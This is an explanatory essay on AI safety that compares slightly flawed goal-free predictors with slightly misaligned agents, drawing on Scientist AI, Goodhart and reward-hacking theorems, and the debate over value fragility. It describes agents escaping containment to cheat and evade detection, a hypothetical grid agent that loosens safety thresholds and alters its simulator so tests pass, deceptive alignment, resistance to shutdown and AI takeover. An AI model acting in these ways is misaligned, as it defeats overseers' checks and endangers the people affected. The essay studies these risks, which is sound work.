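# Almost goal-free or almost aligned: how badly each kind of AI fails when it falls short

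## What do "almost goal-free" and "almost aligned" mean?

AI safety research looks for ways to build very capable AI systems that do not harm people, whether by accident or by pursuing goals that nobody chose for them. One strategy is to build a predictor, a system without goals that outputs probabilities for statements and has no preference about what follows from its answers. Another strategy, called alignment, is to build an agent, a system that selects its outputs because of the outcomes they bring about, and try to give it the goals its designers intended.

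Training a neural network only approximates what its designers intended, so an AI meant to be goal-free or aligned will probably fall slightly short. An almost goal-free predictor gives answers that are still slightly biased towards some outcome. An almost aligned agent is competent, but its goals differ slightly from the intended ones. It is not obvious that either is safe just because the shortfall is small.

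Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to fund a new drug for a chronic lung disease and wants an AI adviser. The adviser could be a predictor or an agent, and the two may have the same medical knowledge. The predictor takes a statement such as "if the ministry funds the drug for everyone over 60, deaths from the disease will fall by a tenth within five years" and returns a probability, such as 0.62. Nothing more happens until an official acts. The agent is given the goal of cutting deaths from the disease, along with access to the drugs budget, the prescribing guidelines and the hospitals' email. It makes a plan, places orders, monitors the figures and adjusts.

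### The three pillars of agency

The two kinds of AI differ in agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the world and act on them. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates affordances with a scale, which can only display weights, and a language model on the internet, which can send e-mails and run code.

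Goal-directedness is the slippery one. On both papers' definition, a goal-directed system breaks a symmetry: it favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine favours winning over losing. A classifier trained by the standard log-likelihood method favours nothing, but one whose designers give double weight to one class does have a preference. A small calculation shows how that works. If 20% of patients with certain symptoms develop a complication, the standard classifier scores best by answering 20%. Count every complication twice and the best-scoring answer becomes 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. The data contain nothing false. The scoring leans, so the answers lean too. (A hospital might even want this, since missing a complication costs more than a false alarm, but 33% is no longer an honest estimate.)

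The 2025 paper claims that loss of human control requires all three pillars, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk. That claim does not cover a pillar that is only almost removed, and researchers disagree about how sharply predictors differ from agents. A useful adviser must also have some affordances. The predictor in the ministry only prints a number, but that number affects where money goes, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a question-answering system can count as an agent that acts through its users. Safety therefore depends mostly on limiting goal-directedness.

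### The Scientist AI in outline

The Scientist AI is the most developed plan for a goal-free predictor. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest technical account.

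Human writing is full of claims that people made for a purpose, and a network that learns to continue such text also learns to imitate those purposes. To avoid this, the design first rewrites most of the training text as records of who claimed what, where and when, a process called contextualization. "The drug halves mortality" becomes "the manufacturer stated in a 2025 press release that the drug halves mortality". The record is true even if the claim is false, and the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. Only direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven statements enter as facts. The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualization but does not yet give a finished algorithm.

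The predictor then learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and the evidence by Bayes' rule. For a statement $y$ in context $x$, the target is $P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$, where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ the data. The predictor can answer directly, or it can average over explanations that a second component proposes. Suppose the most likely explanation, that the drug reduces inflammation in the small airways, has probability 0.7. If the chance of the fall in deaths is 80% under that explanation and 20% otherwise, the average is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. A well-trained predictor gives the same figure both ways. If the two figures differ, as *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out, the predictor's answer depends on how someone splits up the question. Today's frontier language models receive no such training.

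The part of the design that bears most directly on goals is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing rewards or selects a model for the effects its answers have once they are released. The rule covers the training objective, the updates to the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. The ministry's developers may train the adviser on the history of past drugs and ask it to forecast the effects of its own advice. But they may not try out five versions and keep the one whose advice led to the fewest deaths, because that would be selecting for an outcome, which the rule forbids even when the outcome is good. They may include what they observe after release in the data for a later training run, as ordinary records.

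Bengio and colleagues also state the idea as a symmetry. If possible futures share the same past and the prior treats them as interchangeable, then swapping their labels throughout must not change how training treats the predictor. The Bayesian posterior passes the corresponding test exactly. The 2026 paper notes that a real network can fail it by making lopsided errors, and almost certainly does fail it at its random starting point. Clean training is a condition on the training process and does not guarantee that the resulting predictor will pass the test, so the almost goal-free predictor is the case to plan for.

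A scaffold of ordinary program code surrounds the predictor and controls which questions it receives and how its answers are used. The scaffold includes a guardrail, which withholds an output or action when the predicted added risk of harm passes a threshold. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a 55% probability that it would. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure leads to harm, so the scaffold returns a symbol for "no prediction" instead.

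The technical version measures how much an answer raises the log-odds of harm, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, compared with saying nothing. If harm has a 1% chance when the adviser stays silent and 2% when it answers, the increase is about 0.70. Going from one in a million to two in a million gives almost the same increase, 0.69. Because the check measures relative changes in risk, designers have to account for the severity of the harm when they choose which event to guard against and how strict a threshold to set. The comparison also assumes that silence is the cautious option, which may not be true for a ministry in the middle of an epidemic. The 2026 paper leaves such settings to separate analysis. The guardrail also relies on the predictor, so it may share the adviser's slight flaws.

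The scaffold also handles forecasts that help to make themselves true. If the announced risk of the lung drug running out is 5%, clinics order normally, but if it is 80%, they hoard, and the drug may well run out. If both figures are right once published, accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them, and a predictor left to choose could influence whether the drug runs out. The design therefore has the predictor report what would follow from each possible announcement, and the scaffold picks one using written, audited criteria. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), an independent treatment of the problem, also places the choice in the scaffold.

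A scaffold can also turn the whole system into an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a version in which the scaffold receives a goal, draws up a plan and proposes actions, while the predictor supervises. Bengio told Rob Wiblin in an April 2026 interview that an honest predictor can be used to choose actions just by asking it how likely each one is to achieve a goal. He also said that the guarantee he is seeking covers what an AI does on its own because of unintended goals, not what people use it to do for bad ends. The comparison between the two advisers has the same limit. It concerns faults within the system, and a minister who uses an honest forecast to ruin a rival is a problem for both designs.

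### What aligning an agent aims at

Bengio and colleagues (2025) use "alignment" to mean the attempt to embed human values fully in the AI. They contrast it with control, which constrains the system's behaviour from outside, for example with a guardrail, and can be useful when alignment is incomplete. An aligned medical agent would need little or no watching because it would share the ministry's goals, including those nobody thought to write down.

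An AI can end up with the wrong goal in two standard ways. In goal misspecification, the stated goal allows a reading that the people who wrote it did not intend. For example, the ministry asks for fewer hospital deaths from lung disease, and the agent discharges dying patients. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing but the wrong behaviour later. If honest care and good figures always went together in the training cases, the agent may have learned to pursue good figures. Wording the instruction more carefully would not prevent this, because the error is in what the agent learned.

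Agents of this general kind already exist, and they misbehave. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from the summer of 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection. Bengio uses "misalignment" broadly, for AI systems behaving in unintended ways. "Almost aligned" is a narrower term for a competent agent whose goals are nearly right. The Scientist AI has no comparable record because LawZero is still building it, so the evidence about agents includes field reports, while the evidence about the Scientist AI is mostly theorems and design documents.

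### Two kinds of shortfall

The predictor's error is measured against the posterior. If the posterior for the lung drug is 0.62 and the predictor answers 0.66, its error is four percentage points. The posterior can itself be wrong about the world. If the trials were too small to reveal a rare side effect, even a predictor that matches the posterior exactly will underrate that side effect, as everyone else will, and patients will be harmed. This is an honest mistake, as is an error caused by too little computing power. Bengio and colleagues leave the harms of honest, uncoordinated mistakes outside their safety argument. They are concerned with residual drives, which are weak or inconsistent tendencies to favour some outcome that remain in a predictor meant to have none.

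Two predictors can make errors of the same size even though only one predictor's errors are coordinated. Suppose the ministry asks about 100 groups of patients, and every answer is four points away from the posterior. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be up or down, they mostly cancel, and the average across all the groups will typically be wrong by about 0.4 points (4 divided by the square root of 100). If the errors are coordinated so that every one favours the drug, the average is wrong by the full four points. Only the coordinated errors lead the ministry to give the manufacturer a national contract on false grounds.

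Coordinated errors still do not prove that the predictor has a drive. The network may have picked up a crude rule that new drugs work, which would tilt all 100 answers regardless of what the ministry does next. Under LawZero's minimal definition, a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences in some way influence the outputs. One test is to ask the predictor whether the drug reduced deaths in a trial that has already ended, stipulating in one version that the ministry will act on the answer and in the other that a clerk will delete it unread. Nothing released today can change a finished trial, so an honest predictor gives the same number both times. An answer of 0.66 when the ministry will act on it and 0.62 when the clerk will delete it would point to a residual drive. The distinction may matter little to the patients, since a coordinated error does the same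 damage whatever produced it, but it matters a good deal for predicting what the system will do on the next question. Bengio and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds the chance of training producing a predictor with dangerously coordinated errors, under assumptions that need their own examination.

The agent's shortfall is a gap between two sets of preferences, which is much harder to measure. Decision theorists represent preferences by a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Multiplying all the values by ten, or adding a thousand to each, doesn't change the agent's choices, so "the agent's goals are 4% off" has no meaning until someone fixes a scale. Counting shared concerns doesn't help either. If the medical agent shares 49 of the ministry's 50 concerns but gives no weight to patients' consent, calling this a 2% error would be misleading, because the damage depends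 on how much consent matters and on how many deaths the agent can avert by ignoring it.

Distance seems only slightly more informative for probabilities than for goals. An error of four percentage points matters little on an even bet, but on a guardrail question, where the predictor might give 0.1% when the posterior is 4.1%, it could let a dangerous action through. A predictor's average distance from the posterior therefore doesn't show whether its errors fall where they are dangerous, and there is no way to convert a distance in probabilities into a distance in goals.

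"Equally close" could still mean that both systems pass the same tests, or that both are the best their developers could manage with the same money and time. It could also mean that both do the same amount of harm, but then neither could fail worse than the other, by definition. It is more useful to skip this matching and compare how the harm from each kind of system changes as the shortfall shrinks, and how it changes as the system becomes more capable while the shortfall stays the same.

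### What the comparison turns on

A design fails gracefully if a small shortfall causes small, noticeable and reversible harm. Judging that takes four criteria.

The first consideration is the size of the harm. Bengio and colleagues insist on separating its two components, how likely a harmful event is and how severe it would be. An adviser that often gets a dose slightly wrong could have the same expected harm as one with a slim chance of wrecking the health service, but few ministers would be indifferent between them. Harm also has to be measured against a baseline. For a predictor, the baseline can be giving no output. An agent halfway through reorganising the country's lung clinics has no such obvious baseline, and stopping it abruptly might be the worst option available.

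According to the 2025 paper, more computing power makes losing control of agents both more likely and more severe, but brings a Scientist AI closer to its one correct answer. The claim about Scientist AI depends on the shortfall shrinking as the system grows. If a residual drive survives instead, a better-informed predictor has more ways to act on it, and officials who have seen the predictor answer fifty questions correctly will check its next answer less carefully.

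How easily a shortfall can be noticed is a separate question from its size. No one could detect a single funding forecast of 0.66 in place of 0.62, because deaths either fall by a tenth or do not, and both figures allow for either result. Patterns are more revealing. The 2026 paper describes the behavioural signature of intention as reliably reaching an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. By that standard, a drive strong enough to bring about its outcome should leave traces in the record, though perhaps only after the outcome has occurred. An auditor can read the orders and e-mails an agent leaves, but a sufficiently capable agent with something to hide may choose what the auditor finds.

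The last criterion is reversibility. The ministry can stop funding a drug that works less well than expected, but it can't undo the deaths of patients who were waiting for a better one. Bengio and colleagues worry most about an irreversible loss of human control over an agent that resists being switched off, with consequences as severe as human extinction. A predictor can't lock its operators out or sign a twenty-year supply contract, though a minister could sign one based on its forecast.

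## How much is lost when an agent's goals are slightly wrong?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human value has several dimensions and that losing just one can leave a future with almost nothing worth having. This is the best-known argument against accepting an agent that shares nearly all of one's goals, which a health ministry might happily do.

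Yudkowsky makes his case in the essay through examples. A mind with almost every human value except boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over, would find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not the discovery or the help, would produce only the feelings. A third mind would make real discoveries but put no value on conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this case is possible. He claims that more than one such loss would be ruinous, but not that every one would be. The essay doesn't prove this claim, and he says the full defence is spread over most of his earlier blog posts.

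In each case, the agent gives the missing value no weight and has enough power to reshape the future around its other values. A mathematical model can vary that weight and power separately.

### A goal the agent does not count

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a human who gives a robot an incomplete list of goals. Their assumptions are these:

- A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about. The human's utility $U$ is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
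- Resources are limited. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are feasible, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute. At the limit, more of one thing means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's goal, the proxy, depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. It is continuous and increasing in each of them.
- The robot moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states and eventually brings the proxy to its highest achievable level, or raises it indefinitely if there is no highest level. How it searches doesn't matter.
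- The proxy never changes, and nobody stops the robot.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. For example, if the proxy omits patients' comfort and comfort is still above its lowest value, the robot could score higher by reducing comfort slightly and spending the freed resources on something the proxy does count, so the world has not yet settled.

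A low floor need not be a disaster, and the main theorem identifies when it is. Pick any level of utility $u$, however low, and call a state acceptable if it is feasible and has utility of at least $u$. Suppose the set of acceptable states is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. Then every incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to $u$ or below, provided that a missing attribute has a low enough floor. The proof takes four steps:

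1. A continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum, so some acceptable state $s^*$ has the highest proxy score of all acceptable states.
2. Starting from $s^*$, the robot can lower a missing attribute a little and use the slack to raise an attribute that counts. A low enough floor leaves room for this.
3. The new state scores higher than $s^*$, because the proxy ignores the loss. It therefore scores higher than every acceptable state.
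4. The robot's score eventually passes that of $s^*$, and by then the world must have left the acceptable set.

The converse also holds. If the set is not compact for some $u$, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can maximise while utility keeps returning to at least $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a more familiar condition, diminishing returns, guarantees compactness when utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms and the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some positive number. Diminishing returns here means that the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

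The size of the loss depends heavily on each attribute's floor, the lowest value it can take. One example in the paper is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that counts only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1. Leaving out half the attributes therefore loses 29% of the value, which is bad but limited. Losses can be unlimited only if some attribute can become ruinously bad before it reaches its floor.

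The resource assumption also excludes by-products. One objection in the discussion of the forum post *On the fragility of values* is that the world can produce plenty of something nobody maximises, such as carbon dioxide. An agent that omits a goal may likewise serve it by accident, at least until it needs the same resources for its other goals.

Lastly, the robot's goal need not stay fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a human can keep improving outcomes by repeatedly giving the robot a new proxy made of whichever attributes matter most at the time. This requires that the robot waste nothing, change the world slowly enough for the human to react, and not interfere with the updates.

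### Two goods and one budget

Suppose the ministry must divide ten units of money for a group of lung patients between treatment that prolongs life ($a$) and relief of breathlessness ($b$). The true value of a split is $\ln a + \ln b$, with $a + b = 10$, so each further unit of either good is worth less than the one before, and a split that leaves out either good is intolerable. The even split is best and gives a value of $2 \ln 5 = 3.22$.

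An agent that counts only treatment keeps moving money out of relief. When relief is down to 0.01, the true value is $\ln 9.99 + \ln 0.01 = -2.30$, and it falls without limit as relief approaches zero. (Measured by their logarithms, the two goods satisfy the compactness condition exactly.) An agent that counts both goods but weights them 0.9 and 0.1 stops at $a = 9$ and $b = 1$, because moving money in either direction would lower its own score. The true value there is 2.20.

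Logarithmic units are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them into money. An uneven split into $a$ and $b$ is worth as much as an even split of a smaller budget of $2\sqrt{ab}$.

| Agent's weight on treatment | Treatment | Relief | True value | Same value as an even split of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 3.18 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 6.0 |
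| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 2.0 |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.6 |
| 1 (relief omitted) | towards 10 | towards 0 | falls without limit | towards 0 |

A small error in the weights causes very little loss. If the weight on treatment is $0.5 + \delta$, the loss is $-\ln(1 - 4\delta^2)$, or about $4\delta^2$ when $\delta$ is small, so halving a small error cuts the loss to about a quarter. A weight of 0.6 wastes only 2% of the budget, while 0.9 wastes 40%. Omitting a goal is the extreme case, a weight of zero, and a weight of 0.001 on relief is nearly as bad. People could fairly call any of these agents "slightly wrong".

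The logarithms matter too, because they make each good irreplaceable. If the true value were $a + b$, an agent that ignored relief would do no damage. Anyone who applies the fragility argument to real agents therefore has to say which human values are irreplaceable in this way and which ones training is likely to miss.

### Do learned values leave things out?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that training produces omissions of this kind. Grace argues that Yudkowsky's examples show that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero, but reveal little about smaller errors, which are the kind to expect from a system that learns from masses of human data. Grace compares values with faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but even in 2022, networks that had learned from photographs almost never did. Similarly,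 someone who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, but a system that learns them from examples is more likely to get the proportions slightly wrong.

Grace also points out that human values vary between people, and that even one person might reach different values after long reflection, depending on accidents along the way. A future shaped by an AI whose goals fell within that range would be no worse than one in the hands of some other human. Grace allows one important exception. Training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue others. Those other goals could be almost anything, so such a system would not be almost aligned.

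*On the fragility of values* reaches a similar conclusion about unwanted extra goals. It argues that values are fairly robust once someone has fully specified them, and that the fragile part is the initial definition. The two-good example shows that an extra goal is harmless only if it is weak compared with everything else the agent values. Suppose the agent counts treatment and relief correctly but also values paperclips. If each unit of money spent on paperclips adds 0.1 to its score, it buys none, because the money adds more elsewhere. If each unit adds 0.5, it spends six of the ten units on paperclips, and the true value falls to 1.39.

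Grace reports not knowing how to describe a slight difference in goals that would be disastrous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a small example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Their agent moves between three states and tries to maximize its average reward per step. The common state gives no reward and is hard to leave. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1 but leads to the goal state, which gives a large reward and then sends the agent back to the start.

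Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. A full circuit then takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step. Staying in the intermediate state indefinitely yields −1 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it is 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying there yields 5 per step, while the full circuit yields only 105/102, or 1.03. The agent therefore stays there and gets the worst possible true reward, lower than if it had never left the start.

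This agent's goals include everything they should, and it values the goal state at the full 100. But average reward has no diminishing returns, so the agent goes to one extreme or another instead of compromising, and a small error can change which extreme it chooses.

A trained system could also plausibly make this error. People often choose things for what they lead to, and a system that learns from their choices may conclude that they like those things for their own sake. Marklund and colleagues (2025) prove that a common learning method makes this mistake when people compare single steps with the future in mind. An agent at the ministry might notice that officials always approve hospital admissions, which lead to recoveries, and learn to value full beds. However, the theorem about disaster covers only the three-state example. Its relevance elsewhere depends on how often real environments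 also have good states that an agent can rarely visit and poor but promising states in which it can linger.

To apply Yudkowsky's conclusion to trained agents, someone has to show that training leaves an irreplaceable value with a weight near zero, or that tipping points like this one are common. They also have to show that the agent will have enough power, for long enough, to reach the bad region before anyone corrects it. Grace's side has to show that the learned goals stay close to ours across all the options a capable agent could find, including very strange ones, and not just on average in familiar cases. The face analogy doesn't establish this, because a network that generates faces produces typical examples of what it has learned, while an agent searches for whatever scores highest.

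### Searching with a noisy score

The danger in such a search is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure that tracks a goal to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure strongly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as the true goal plus an error, and proves that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. The bell curve is light-tailed, while financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed case.

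Suppose an agent scores a huge number of plans, and each score is the plan's true value plus an error. The true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow the same curve, a plan that scores 20 most likely has a true value near 10 and an error near 10, because two deviations of 10 are far more probable than one of 20. A high score is then still a sign of a good plan. Now suppose the error exceeds a large number $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. About one plan in 8,000 then has an error above 20, while fewer than one in $10^{88}$ has a true value that high. Almost every plan that scores 20 is therefore an ordinary plan with an error near 20.

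In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove theorems about an agent that accepts only options scoring above a threshold, where the score is the option's true value plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the accepted options back to what random choice would give. If the error has very light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises indefinitely. The optimisation in the heavy-tailed case ends up useless rather than harmful, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for it.

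Ordinary tests give little warning of it. For errors that follow a power law, such as the $1/x^3$ above, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb. If the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, selecting anything narrower than the top 14% of options is risky. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

Optimisation becomes harmful when large errors tend to occur where true value is low. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. When the two follow a joint bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, raising the score still raises the goal. But they also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the error tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, and in that case the goal falls to its minimum as the score rises. The agent that omits relief of breathlessness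 has the same problem. Its score is $\ln a$ and the true value is $\ln a + \ln b$, so its error is $-\ln b$, which grows as relief disappears.

### What a penalty for straying does and does not bound

Developers use a standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train language models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from a reference policy, which is the model's behaviour before this stage. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

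$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P$ gives the new policy's probability for each output and $Q$ gives the reference policy's.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity is light-tailed under the reference policy, its average cannot rise far while this divergence stays small. So when true value is light-tailed, a policy held very close to the reference can gain little of it.

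The limit on divergence does not bound the measured reward if that reward is heavy-tailed. For any target reward, however high, and any divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target within that divergence. One can construct such a policy by raising the total probability of outputs with rewards above a very large number $t$ to $c/t$. These outputs then add about $c$ or more to the average reward. As $t$ grows, the divergence this requires shrinks to zero, because under a heavy tail such outputs were already not so rare. The policy's measured reward is high, but it behaves almost exactly as before and is no more useful. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find such a policy, but a high reward with a low divergence does not prove success.

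The limit on divergence also doesn't bound the harm from rare acts. Suppose the reference policy would issue a disastrous order once in a billion decisions and the trained agent issues it once in a thousand. If nothing else changes, the divergence is only about 0.013, whereas picking the best-scoring of 8,192 answers gives a divergence of about 8. The formula averages over everything the agent does and doesn't account for how bad any one act would be.

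Kwa and colleagues also looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of text samples. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one set was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, though they could search only a small fraction of the possible texts. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, strong optimisation should keep helping. But other researchers had already seen it backfire, probably because the errors are not independent of true value.

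A small counterexample from the same paper shows why this matters. True value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for options whose true value is outside the range −1 to 1, but options inside that range have a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2. Every error is light-tailed and averages zero. But as the threshold rises, nearly all the options that pass it come from the noisy range, so their average true value can never exceed about 1.

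### What happens to real reward models

The experiment that set the pattern, by Leo Gao and colleagues in 2023, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxies to imitate it. As optimisation against a proxy increased, the gold score rose and then fell. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) writes the curve for picking the best of $n$ answers as

$$R_{\text{gold}} = d_0 + d_1\sqrt{K} - d_2 K,$$

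where $K$ stands for the divergence from the reference policy. With $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 0.1$, the gain peaks at 2.5 when $K = 25$ and has vanished by $K = 100$. For any positive values of $d_1$ and $d_2$, going four times past the best divergence wipes out the entire gain. The same decline appears in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on people's choices without a separate reward model.

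Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far it makes sense to optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their model, with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality between answers and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given request. Two separate limits apply to how much a policy can gain. A policy that strays by $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, regardless of how much information it has. Also, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so no policy can do better than pick the best relevant answer among those. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

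The test of this prediction used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, the predicted square-root-of-a-logarithm curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, though a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. On this curve, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%, and optimising beyond what the data support risks making the answers worse.

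A decline is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks everything correctly. A proxy can also pass its tests and still work poorly in use. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before they judge beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them.

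These results count against the optimistic reading of Grace's argument, because reward models learn from examples, as Grace recommends, and strong search still finds their errors. The results don't support Yudkowsky's more dramatic conclusion either. The damage is usually padded, flattering or invented answers, but the systems that produced them had little power to do anything worse.

### Why competence raises the cost of an error

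In the two-good example, the agent that counts only treatment does more damage as it becomes more capable, even though its goal stays equally wrong. The even split has a true value of 3.22. If the agent can shift one unit of money from that split, the true value falls to 3.18. If it can shift three units, the value falls to 2.77, and at 4.99 units it falls to −2.30.

Early results can also be misleading. If the ministry had been spending two units on treatment and eight on relief, the same agent would first improve the outcome from 2.77 to 3.22, at an even split, and then make it worse. People would have good reason to be pleased with the agent until that point.

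The agent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, by contrast, stops at nine and one however capable it becomes, so the loss from its error is limited. Competence might also enlarge the budget, by cutting waste or finding cheaper drugs. Once the budget passes 16.7 units, this agent's lopsided split is worth more than an even split of the original ten. The agent that omits relief would need about 2,500 units to match that even split with relief at 0.01, and ten times as much each time relief fell by another factor of ten. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Grace is about which of these agents training will produce.

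Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) generalise the point about competence in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that when an objective judges an agent purely by outcomes, incompetence is usually harmless. A coding agent that makes random changes to an electricity grid's software will struggle to get even one change accepted. But a highly capable agent rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would reduce outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

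Their main theorem is that designers must supply at least $D/p$ bits of information to make such an objective safe. Here $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. $D$ measures the gap between the safety threshold and the result of optimising an arbitrary goal. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a result of about 0.01 from an arbitrary goal, and a $p$ of one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits.

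A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so human labelling could not plausibly provide 2.3 billion bits. But that is only about 290 megabytes, much less than the text that language models learn from. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues (2026) relax this to allow groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the minimum number of bits would stay very large. Grace's case depends on learned values generalising much better than that. Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a poor objective can be better than doing nothing if the agent optimises weakly enough, which is the idea behind agents that optimise only mildly.

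Experiments have not settled whether a faulty objective does more harm in larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects findings in both directions. More capable agents often exploit a faulty reward more thoroughly, getting a higher measured score but a lower true one. But in Gao's experiments the size of the policy made little difference, and under direct alignment methods a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. Larger models may learn the intended goal more accurately but also exploit the remaining error more effectively, so a smaller error does not guarantee a smaller loss.

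## Can an almost aligned agent be worse than a plainly misaligned one?

Two arguments suggest that the harm an agent does doesn't fall steadily as its goals approach ours. If it did, any progress in alignment would be worth having, even if nobody ever achieved full alignment. The first argument is that an agent that puts only a tiny weight on human survival might still let people live, which would remove much of the harm long before the agent was well aligned. The second points the other way: an agent that cares a great deal about people but has some detail wrong could treat them worse than an agent that doesn't care at all.

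### What sparing humanity would cost

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that a superintelligent agent with no interest in people would kill them. He gives several reasons. The agent could use the energy in the living world. If it left the biosphere alone but took the sun's output, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence could also build a second, which might become a rival. He compares people to horses, which survived the arrival of the car only because some people like them.

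Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training on human feedback, replied in the comments that the argument needs numbers. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase the agent's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Sparing people would mainly delay the agent, since industrial growth at full speed would wreck the climate. Keeping the Earth livable might slow it down by about a month. If the agent has ten billion years and its resources are proportional to the time it has to use them, a month is one part in 120 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

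A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, or a little over a cent from every million people. Christiano points out that most societies would spend far more than that on things such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

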